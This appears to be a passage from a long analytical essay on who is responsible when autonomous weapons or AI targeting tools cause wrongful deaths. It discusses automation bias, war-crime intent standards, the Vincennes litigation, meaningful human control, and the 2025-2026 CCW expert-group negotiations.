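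The philosopher John Danaher predicted in 2016 that people would want to punish somebody even when nobody deserved it. He called this a retribution gap and warned that it could produce scapegoats. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes how operators might become scapegoats for technical failures, or people might use machines to escape punishment. The experiments cannot settle who deserves blame, but they are a good reason not to let public anger decide it.

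### One shootdown under three conditions

Suppose a frigate's air-defence system is in automatic mode and labels a small passenger plane as a hostile drone. The operator on watch could stop the engagement but does not, and a missile kills all nine people on board. Who is to blame depends on facts that a news report would probably leave out.

In the first version, the trust was warranted and the error was bad luck. Dozens of drones were attacking the frigate. In realistic tests of such attacks, 998 of every 1,000 hostile labels had been correct, and no available system did better. The plane's radio and transponder had both failed, and it had strayed into the drones' path, flying at a drone's speed. The operator called it on the radio and checked the radar track before time ran out.

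In the second version, the operator should have known better. It was a quiet night, and the screen showed the object climbing along an airline route, which the drones never did. The operator had practised on this kind of false alarm and had 90 seconds to stop the missile, but did not look at the track.

In the third version, the night and the track were the same, but the navy had taught the operator to trust the label. No exercise had included a wrong label, and standing orders told crews not to interfere unless they were certain of an error. Two years earlier, testers had reported that the system sometimes confused climbing light aircraft with drones. Officials had neither corrected the fault nor told the crews about it.

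| | Bad luck | Careless operator | Navy taught trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Not to blame | Mostly to blame | Little or no blame |
| Captain | Must explain the risk taken, but is not to blame | Shares the blame if the operator's carelessness was known | To blame only if aware of the fault |
| Trainers and officials | Not to blame | Not to blame | Mostly to blame |
| Is there a gap? | Yes, in culpability | No | No, but many hands could hide the fault |

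*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) holds that a person deserves blame only if they are aware of the situation, able to intervene and free to decide. The careless operator had the time and authority to intervene but did not know that the object was a plane. This ignorance is no excuse, because the information was on the screen and it was the operator's job to look at it. The paper calls people negligent if they do not consider the probable harm, and reckless if they can foresee it but do nothing. An operator who noticed the climb and let the missile go anyway would be reckless, which is worse.

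The operator whom the navy taught to trust the label also failed to look, but was given no reason to think looking mattered. How much this excuses the operator depends on how obvious the error was. Investigators could test this as they would test a suspect target file, by giving the same track to other people with the same training. If most of them also fail to stop the missile, the training course is mainly at fault.

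Only the case of bad luck leaves a real responsibility gap, and it is a narrow one. Nobody deserves punishment, but the captain and the government that approved the weapon still have to explain the risk they took, and the families have a strong claim to compensation. The same gap would exist if a careful human lookout had made the same identification on the same evidence.

A navy has an obvious interest in describing the third version as the first, or in blaming the operator, as in the second. To tell the three versions apart, investigators would need the test reports, the training syllabus, the standing orders and a record of what the screen showed. If the navy has lost or withheld these, what looks like a responsibility gap may only reflect missing evidence.

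The bad-luck defence would be harder to sustain if the weapon kept learning at sea. The figure of 998 in 1,000 describes the software the testers examined, and after months of learning the frigate's software might be quite different. Matthias would say that nobody controlled what it had become. But the officials who let it keep learning without retesting it chose to rely on a figure they had reason to think was out of date. They controlled that choice and can fairly be blamed for it.

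## What existing law can reach when nobody intended the attack

The careless operator in the frigate example deserves most of the blame for nine deaths, but a court would probably not convict the operator of a war crime. The crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and the operator meant to shoot down a drone. The victims' families could instead try to hold the commander, the state or the manufacturer liable. Misplaced trust hinders several of these claims, though not always for the same reason.

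This crime could not apply to the Patriot crews of 2003, because they killed American and allied airmen. Fratricide comes under each country's own military law, which often punishes carelessness. In April 2002, an American F-16 pilot in Afghanistan mistook Canadian soldiers' live-fire training for an attack and dropped a bomb that killed four of them. The US Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter, but in 2004 it settled for a finding of dereliction of duty, a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700.

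### The intent to attack civilians

The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. Article 8 makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. The prosecutor must prove that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack, according to the Case Matrix Network, an online guide to the elements of international crimes. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge for every crime unless the Statute provides otherwise. Under that rule, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required mental state. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable.

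An operator who sincerely accepts a false label therefore has a very strong defence. In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) imagines that the Patriot that hit the Tornado had shot down a civilian aircraft instead, and warns that automation bias or complacency could leave the operator without the mental state that the crime requires. Greater trust in the machine strengthens the defence, and the label on the screen helps to show that the belief was honest. To overcome it, a prosecutor would need evidence that the operator knew the label was false, such as a log showing that someone who approved a strike on a school had opened a recent picture of its playground.

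An officer's intent is harder to judge when software marks many people at once. Suppose an officer believed the reported finding that 90 per cent of the people on Lavender's list had links to Hamas, and approved attacks on 50 of them. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 50 were correctly marked is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. The officer could believe each man was probably a fighter and still be almost certain that at least one was not. A prosecutor could argue that the officer knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the officer never meant a civilian to be the object of any attack.

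No court has had to choose between these arguments. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reports that nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI targeting systems.

### Whether taking a risk is enough

A lower standard, recklessness, would let a court convict someone who saw a risk of killing civilians and took it without good reason. Many lawyers also use the term *dolus eventualis* when a person foresees a harmful result and accepts that it may happen. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that Article 30 excludes both, and that the ICC confirmed this in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

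The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough. Prosecutors had to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, as quoted by the Case Matrix Network. If their status was in doubt, prosecutors also had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victims were combatants, so an unreasonable mistake would be no defence. The tribunal stated in a later case, *Prlić* (2013), that negligence is not enough, although "should have been aware" sounds like negligence.

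Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes the common claim that recklessness is enough for war crimes in general. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states this as a rule in its study of customary law, but Cox points out that it cites only one judgment in support, which concerned a prison camp. Another judgment, *Galić*, relied on an ICRC commentary. Cox, a former US Army lawyer, concludes that recklessness is enough only in limited conditions. He is right that the authorities rely on one another, which leaves the standard uncertain outside the ICC. At the ICC, the text of the Statute is a much bigger obstacle to convicting someone for recklessness.

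Suppose an operator is prosecuted after an air-defence system shoots down an airliner by mistake. The table shows how much sincere overtrust in the system would help the operator's defence under each legal standard.

| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove | Does sincere overtrust defeat the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The operator meant to attack civilians | Yes |
| Knowledge | The operator knew that the attack would hit civilians | Yes |
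| Recklessness | The operator saw a serious risk of hitting civilians and took it without good reason | Usually, because the operator saw no serious risk |
| Negligence | A reasonable operator would have seen the risk | Only if a reasonable operator with the same training would also have trusted the label |

Recklessness only partly solves the problem of accountability for unintended attacks. Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) supports a standard based on risk because it would cover someone who knowingly accepts that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. But Bo finds that even this standard would fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because the machine changes what people notice and understand about the risk.

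A recklessness standard would be more useful against commanders and officials who have read a weapon's test reports. It could also discourage them from reading the reports, since a commander who does not know of a fault cannot consciously disregard it. Requiring them to acknowledge known defects in writing would remove that excuse.

Failing to stop a weapon raises a separate problem. Suppose an operator sees that an automatic gun is about to hit an airliner and deliberately lets it fire. Coco thinks it would not be difficult to hold the operator responsible, because the conduct is plainly intentional. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) raises a doubt. Criminal law usually treats a failure to act as equivalent to an act only for crimes defined by a result, such as causing death. The First Additional Protocol defines unlawful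 attacks on civilians by result, but the Rome Statute defines them by conduct, such as directing an attack, which an operator who only watched may not have done. This matters because Bo expects failures of supervision to become the main human cause of wrongful attacks as machines do more of the work.

### Commanders

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The prosecutor must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, and it seems to suit a general who ignored warnings about a weapon.

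But a commander can be responsible under Article 28 only if a subordinate commits a crime. Rethinking SLIC notes that a robot cannot form the intent that a crime requires, so there may be no crime for which the commander is responsible when a robot errs. If overtrust means that the operator committed no crime either, it can protect both the operator and the commander from liability. Article 28 still applies in the ordinary case in which a crew deliberately turns its weapon on civilians.

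A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with launching the attack, which the Statute allows even if the commander acted through an innocent crew. This charge fits a machine's error better because it concerns the commander's own decision to use the weapon in that place. But the prosecutor must again prove intent. If a commander sends a drone into a crowded town knowing that it attacks anything that moves, a court may have little choice but to infer an intent to attack civilians. A commander who trusted an inflated accuracy figure has the same defence as the operator.

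### States

States are responsible for what their armed forces do. The First Additional Protocol makes this explicit and requires a state that violates the Protocol to pay compensation where the case demands it. A claimant usually has to prove only that the state breached an obligation, not that anyone had criminal intent.

The outcome can depend on which obligation the claim invokes. If a state is accused of directing an attack at civilians, it can reply that it took them for a military target, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rule. A claim under the duty of precaution is stronger, because it depends on what the attacker could feasibly have done to check the target. Misplaced trust can support such a claim. In the version of the frigate example where the navy taught its crews to trust the label, officials had a report of the fault and never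 passed it on. The navy as a whole both knew about the fault and controlled the missile, although no single person did.

ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, would make claims of this kind easier. It treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Under this reading, the user must assess, before activation, every strike the weapon might carry out over the whole area and period in which it is active. Activating a weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles might trigger it would itself be an indiscriminate attack, which the paper compares to "blind firing". A criminal trial would also have to focus on what the user knew at activation, which could be hours before the strike.

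The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins. No weapon could meet a literal reading of its demand that every possible strike be lawful, since even a guided missile can go astray. Its qualification that users must account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes makes the demand more practical. The ICRC chose not to cover accountability or software that only advises on targets, so its paper has little direct bearing on the approvals in Gaza or Minab.

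If a weapon can rewrite its own rules, it may be unclear whether its attack counts as an act of the state. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that the state remains responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon's use. For weapons that learn beyond limits set in advance, it proposes treating the weapon like an organ of the state, as the law already treats an army. The state would then be responsible for what the weapon does without anyone first having to identify a culpable person.

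Even a strong claim needs a court that can hear it. Neither the United States nor Iran had joined the ICC when missiles hit the school in Minab. The International Court of Justice can hear disputes between states, but only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Individuals cannot bring cases there, so victims depend on a government willing to sue for them.

### The *Vincennes* families in court

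The deaths on Iran Air flight 655 led to both domestic lawsuits and a claim between states. Some of the victims' families sued the United States for the Navy crew's negligence and several companies for alleged design defects in Aegis. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The court accepted that it could hear claims for damages over military action. But people can sue the US government only where Congress has consented, and Congress had excluded claims arising from combat "during time of war". The judges held that this exclusion covered the undeclared fighting in the Persian Gulf. They reasoned that Congress did not want troops in combat to worry about lawsuits, and that it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence when war harms so many other innocent people. They also doubted that many Americans would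 want to punish troops for harm done in self-defence. They wrote that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

The companies did not share the government's immunity, but the court protected them too. It held that during combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom authorised force is directed. Allowing a claim against the makers of Aegis would create such a duty.

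This reasoning is hard to accept in a case of mistaken identity. The crew directed force at the passengers only because they had misidentified the plane. The families argued that faults in Aegis had contributed to this error, yet the error became the reason their claim failed. The case ended before trial, so the court never decided whether Aegis was defective.

American families also lost in court over the *Stark*, the frigate whose Phalanx stayed in standby while two missiles struck the ship. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), relatives of the dead sailors claimed that the Phalanx was defective. Another federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because a trial would have risked revealing military secrets.

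Contractors have a further defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that this defence can protect a company if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers that only the company knew about. The defence would suit the maker of a confusing display that the Navy had approved in detail, but it fits machine learning less well. A specification that demands 95 per cent accuracy does not determine which objects the software will get wrong, so the company may struggle to show that the government approved the feature that caused the deaths.

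Iran's government achieved more than the families had. In 1989 it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under civil aviation treaties. The United States challenged the court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in February 1996, nearly eight years after the attack and before any ruling. The United States expressed deep regret and, without accepting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian dead, with $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The settlement included no finding about what the crew or the designers had done wrong.

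### What autonomy adds to ordinary mistakes

People often escape prosecution for mistakes in war even when no autonomous weapon is involved. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building the Taliban had seized. According to US Central Command's investigation, their targeting system at first directed them to an open field, so they chose a nearby building that fitted a verbal description. When the plane moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to their choice, so more trust in the system might have saved the hospital.

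The military disciplined 16 people, with measures including reprimands and removal from command, but prosecuted nobody. Central Command accepted that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not consider the attack a war crime, because the crew did not know they were firing on a hospital. Human Rights Watch had written to the defense secretary in December 2015 that serious violations committed recklessly are war crimes. Cox opens his article with this letter as an example of the claim he disputes. He argues that a broad recklessness standard would turn many accidents into war crimes.

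Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who also advises the ICC's prosecutor, thinks critics of autonomous weapons should compare them with this record. He argues that an accountability gap counts against these weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to Bo and other critics, he adds that automation bias is a problem only when the machine is wrong, and that the danger when it is right is that a person will overrule it. He would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this.

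Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that militaries often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole system. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors when armed forces mostly use humans and machines together and good statistics on human errors are lacking. Heller is right about the comparison that matters most to civilians, how many of them die. But fewer deaths would not explain any particular death or compensate the victim's family, and Bo is right that a poor record with human soldiers is no reason to accept the same from machines.

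Autonomy adds difficulties that were absent at Kunduz. The gunship's crew picked out the building themselves, so investigators could ask what they had seen and believed. When a weapon searches for its own targets, nobody has a belief about the particular object it attacks. Bo cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who questions whether an attack caused by a weapon's failure is an act of its user. Prosecutors must also show that the user's conduct caused the deaths, which usually depends on whether they were foreseeable. Prosecutors may be unable to show this if nobody can explain why the software chose a target.

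Autonomy also worsens the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread across many people. Bo describes "forced errors", in which earlier decisions make a person's final mistake inevitable. But a machine can record every measurement and label, which could give investigators better evidence than a frightened crew's memories.

### A ban, a new crime or compensation

Human Rights Watch has long cited the difficulty of holding anyone accountable as a reason to ban fully autonomous weapons. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it argued that commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers would all probably escape liability for such a weapon's unlawful acts. Victims would have no redress, it said, and the threat of punishment would deter nobody. It renewed its call for a treaty in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*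 (2026), published days before a November conference of states in Geneva.

A ban would prevent some of these cases, which no reform of the courts can do. Heller objects that if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians, banning it because no one could be punished would lead to more civilian deaths. That objection depends on evidence that hardly exists yet for weapons that search for and attack people in towns. A ban would leave the law unchanged for software that proposes targets and for ordinary mistakes like Kunduz. It would therefore address the risks of one type of weapon better than it would address the general lack of accountability.

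Another option is to make reckless or negligent attacks a crime. Only a negligence standard would cover most cases of sincere overtrust, since overtrusting operators do not see the risk. But it could also turn operators into a moral crumple zone in court, and *Humanity in War* warns that the law may blame users who had little influence on the outcome. A prosecutor could use a recording of the operator's screen to show negligence, so the operator would be much easier to convict than the officials who wrote the training course.

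Legislators could reduce this danger by basing the crime on the decision to field a weapon. An official who knew of a serious fault and neither corrected it nor warned the crews would be an obvious defendant. States could add such a crime to national military law without waiting for an amendment to the Rome Statute, although few governments want to make their own officials easier to prosecute.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes reserving criminal law for serious wrongdoing and creating a separate system of compensation. In *War Torts* (2022), she argues that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. Families would not have to prove what an operator believed, so neither automation bias nor the complexity of the software would defeat their claim. States would also have a financial reason to prevent errors.

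War torts would be the most direct remedy for misplaced trust because they do not depend on anyone's state of mind, but they have serious drawbacks. A rich state might treat payment as the price of continuing to use a bad weapon. If both sides were shelling a city, someone would have to decide which one caused a death there. States have also shown little enthusiasm for paying, even when they broke the law. A family may also want to know why their relative died, which payment does not explain. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* tries to meet that demand with "imputed accountability", which assigns accountability when no individual can bear it and political accountability fails.

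### Duties to log, investigate and report

All these remedies except a ban work better with good records. Many armed forces could improve their records now, without first agreeing on what counts as recklessness. A useful log would record the software version and mode, the sensor data, any warnings, and what the operator saw and did. Investigators would still need the test reports, training materials and orders.

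Such records can help either side. They might undermine a claim of honest mistake by showing that an officer approved a target despite a visible warning, or they might show that the warning never reached the officer. Investigators of the Navy F/A-18 shootdown had no full record of this kind.

States must already repress grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and suppress other violations, according to a report on human responsibility for autonomous weapons by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2022). But if investigators look only for war crimes, they may close the file once they find that nobody intended the harm. An inquiry into misplaced trust needs to start there and ask why the belief behind the attack was wrong. The draft text under negotiation in Geneva in 2026 would have required autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted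 to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

Armed forces have some good reasons to keep logs secret. An enemy who learned which radar tracks confuse a weapon could exploit the fault. Crews may also report near misses less honestly if they expect prosecutors to read the reports. Military aviation addresses this second problem by separating safety investigations from disciplinary ones, so a pilot can admit a mistake to the safety team without providing evidence for a trial. Armed forces could do the same for autonomous weapons and give the full technical record to an inspector outside the chain of command. The inspector could publish the cause of an attack and tell victims' families what happened, while withholding details that would help an enemy.

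## Meaningful human control: what it requires and what states have agreed

After a wrong attack, logs and inquiries can help to show whether a person really decided on it. Many governments and campaigners want rules to ensure that a person really decides before an attack, an aim they usually call meaningful human control. Governments have debated it in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the CCW expert group, in which any state can block a decision, agreed on a text that calls for "control and human judgment", which is less than people who use the word "meaningful" want.

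### What makes control meaningful

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this promised little unless the government explained what the human would do, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

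Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), writing for Article 36, gave two premises behind "meaningful human control": that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not in control. They asked for predictable technology, accurate information for its users, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable. The phrase "individual attacks" left the scope of control unclear, because an attack can mean one missile or several hours of fighting.

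Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) proposed three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

The third condition also applies to people who are far away when the weapon fires. A navy that teaches its crews to trust a label that testers have found unreliable fails this condition before anyone goes on watch. Horowitz and Scharre also wanted the debate to start from the control people have over ordinary weapons, since a standard that no existing weapon could meet would reveal nothing about autonomy.

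### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft, start from the whole system of people and machines. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would brake for a child has this control even when no child appears.

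Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A tester can check for tracking by changing a fact that should matter and seeing whether the attack changes. For example, the weapon should hold fire if the soldiers in view surrender.

Their second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others can fairly hold them responsible for the results.

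Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. On the open ocean, a ship's gun in automatic mode, set to fire only at objects approaching at missile speed, may track its captain's reasons better than a tired sailor would. The captain can satisfy tracing by understanding those settings and accepting responsibility for them. If an airliner route crosses the same water, the same gun with the same settings may no longer track the captain's reasons.

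The account is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A commander may want speed while the commander's lawyer wants another look at the target, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions do not determine how the system should weigh the two. Both conditions are also matters of degree, so a regulator would have to decide how much tracking is enough.

### An operator who approves everything

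Suppose software proposes 200 targets in a day, 20 of them wrong, and an officer approves them all. The officer is conscious of approving each target but is not informed in the sense Horowitz and Scharre require. Tracking also fails, because the same 200 attacks would have gone ahead without the officer, so the people and the software together respond to facts no better than the software does alone.

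The tracing condition could still be satisfied by someone else, such as a general who ordered officers to accept the list, knew how often it was wrong and understood that the deaths would be the general's responsibility. The general could then be held responsible, but no one would stop a wrong attack.

An officer's approval rate does not by itself show whether the officer has control. If the officer rejected one in ten of the day's 200 targets at random, the 20 refusals might look diligent. On average, only two of them would be wrong targets, leaving 18 among the 180 approved, so the list would still be 10 per cent wrong. Control in the sense of tracking requires the officer to reject wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones.

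The officer needs time, information and authority for that, and plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. Extra time does not help an officer whose file contains only an outdated entry. Someone who has seen a playground in a recent picture cannot save the school if orders allow only a superior to remove targets and the superior is unavailable. A gun crew may have the evidence and authority to stop an engagement, but too little time.

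Britain's parliamentary human rights committee took a similar view of automated decisions in general. In its September 2026 report, quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee said that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick, a British government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

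An essay in Asia Times argues that targeting requires judgments about the particular target and the likely harm to civilians, and that these cannot be left to machines. An officer who approves everything the machine proposes is still leaving those judgments to it.

### Too vague or too strict

Governments can all endorse meaningful human control while meaning different things by it. Supporters of the term reply that the law of war already relies on open terms, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm, and that armed forces have worked out what these mean in practice. That is a fair reply, but decades of military manuals and some court judgments help explain those terms. A fixed minimum time for human review would be a poor substitute, because a minimum that suits a planned strike on a warehouse would leave a ship undefended.

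The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2019) makes a different objection, based on how armed forces choose targets. In a planned air strike, commanders set the aims, analysts find and check targets, lawyers review them, and specialists choose a weapon and estimate the damage. The pilot may then release a guided bomb at a building hidden by cloud. If meaningful control required whoever releases the weapon to judge the target personally, much ordinary bombing would lack it. Ekelhof concludes that the debate should examine control across the whole targeting process.

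Her argument defeats any standard based only on the operator. It is less of a problem for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who also count designers and commanders. But in her example, somebody has checked that particular building. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that when a human chooses the target in advance, the attacker can fully meet the legal duty to verify it before using the weapon. The article cites national manuals consistent with this, including a Norwegian one that requires a planned attack to find "the right person". When a weapon searches for its own targets, its users can check the kind of target and the area in advance, but not the object it will hit.

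Spreading control over many people also raises the problem of many hands again, because it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. An armed force that relies on the wider process for control should therefore be able to name who checked each fact and when.

### The American standard

The US Department of Defense avoids the word "control" in its main rule. Directive 3000.09 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. In a 2018 paper for the CCW group, the United States argued that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A homing missile that steers itself to a chosen tank may do this better than an unguided shell, even though nobody controls the missile in flight.

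The argument works well for weapons that follow a target somebody has chosen. It is weaker in cases of misplaced trust, because a commander who misunderstands a weapon may launch a different attack from the one they intended.

The directive does contain safeguards against that. A weapon must keep its engagements within the time frame and area that its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this senior review. The Patriot and the Phalanx fit that description, so the exemption covers the kind of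 weapon with the best-documented accidents. The directive also sets no minimum time for a decision and no rate at which operators must catch errors.

The White House ordered the update in June 2026, with a deadline of 3 September. Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, relies on the 2023 text, in which an operator is a person, so the judgment reserved to operators is human judgment. A rewrite could keep the phrase "appropriate levels" and still make major changes, for example to which weapons need senior approval.

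### The draft of December 2025

The CCW expert group worked from 2024 to 2026 on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, states that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts and lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

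Several of its provisions address the problems that lead to unintended engagements. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if the weapon's effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. A user cannot anticipate those effects without knowing how the weapon behaves in those conditions, so the prohibition comes close to requiring calibrated trust.

The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, which limits how much harm a hidden fault can do. They should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. They should ensure that people can switch it off in time or that it can disable itself. A weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission, including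 through machine learning during use, unless a person steps in.

Under the draft, states should use realistic testing and proper training to make sure that commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do. States should also prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The draft also calls for understandable displays, guidance and training to lower the risk of unintended engagements. The evidence on such remedies is mixed, and the draft does not call for states to check whether theirs work.

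Its passage on accountability says that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. States must ensure that individuals are accountable and must have effective internal procedures for investigating possible IHL violations. The duty to investigate might not cover an honest mistake that broke no law, even though the same cause could lead to another mistaken attack.

### What survived in September 2026

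The group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September, after a week in which the chair and the delegations removed or softened several provisions. The table compares the December draft with the outcome, as far as it can be determined from delegates' speeches before and after the adoption.

| December 2025 draft | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Probably kept in some form |
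| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Still in the draft that week, final form uncertain |
| Use only against military objects | Dropped by July |
| No significant changes by the weapon to its own mission | Dropped at the end of the week |
| No making or transferring of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Dropped on 3 September |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Dropped |
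| Measures against automation bias | Probably kept among the measures to reduce risk |
| Accountability cannot pass to machines | Probably kept, without detail on putting it into practice |

On 3 September, the chair told delegates why the clause on making and transferring weapons had been deleted, according to a United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he feared that "should" would weaken obligations they already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

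The limit on weapons changing their own missions lasted until the final day. That afternoon, another United Nations transcript shows, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the clause to allow a weapon to act by itself within mission limits that a person had already authorised. The following week, France listed this limit among the subjects missing from the report, along with reviews of modified weapons, the technical details of testing, and how to put accountability into practice, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These omissions matter most for a weapon that keeps learning after its tests, since the test results may no longer apply.

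It is less clear whether the adopted report kept the limits on time and area. They were still in the draft on 1 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which urged states to keep them. A week later the chair said that the report specified how people exercise control and judgment, while Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on applying them in practice. Both accounts may be right if the group kept a shorter list.

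The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects has stronger support. The chair and France both said that the report contains prohibitions, and France did not name this one as missing. The chair also described a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". He chose this wording because understanding itself is difficult to guarantee. This wording lets a state comply by providing a good manual, even if the commander has not read it.

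The CCW states agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This principle prevents a government from blaming the computer, but it does not help decide which of several people should answer for a wrong attack, and it does not directly address a responsibility gap.

Two changes to the wording affect what counts as control. The draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". United Nations records show that Greece accepted this because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" before both "control" and "judgment".

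According to Italy's account, the report also allows people to exercise control indirectly. In 2025, the chair had asked delegates whether people could exercise control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can, a crew that chooses a Harpy's search area and the radars it looks for may still be in control after launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept this only if the weapon still responded to the facts that matter. A drone that detects only radar signals would not detect an ambulance parked beside the radar.

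### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair told delegates that a system's capabilities determine whether it fits this description, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, the description covers a weapon with an automatic mode even while its crew approves every shot. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets and a whole category, in nearly the same way as the Pentagon's directive.

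Legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts that the definition is settled. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he points out that earlier drafts covered only technology that was "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The new wording could include a loose network in which different sensors and computers contribute to each attack. States might then have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon but may feed data to one.

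The definition also appears to exclude software that proposes targets for people to approve, like the systems in Gaza and Iran, if nothing can fire without that approval. A state could therefore keep a weapon outside the rules by building in an approval button that its officers always press. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) had warned about loopholes in an earlier draft and argued that states must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks meaningful human control. Such a rule would require states to examine the quality of the approval, which the adopted definition may let them avoid as long as an approval exists.

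### The ICRC's proposed prohibitions

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for two new bans, one on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and one on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only within strict limits. In August 2026, the ICRC accepted the group's draft as a good basis for negotiation but proposed adding the ban on weapons that target people, which would cover those triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It also wanted to restore the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

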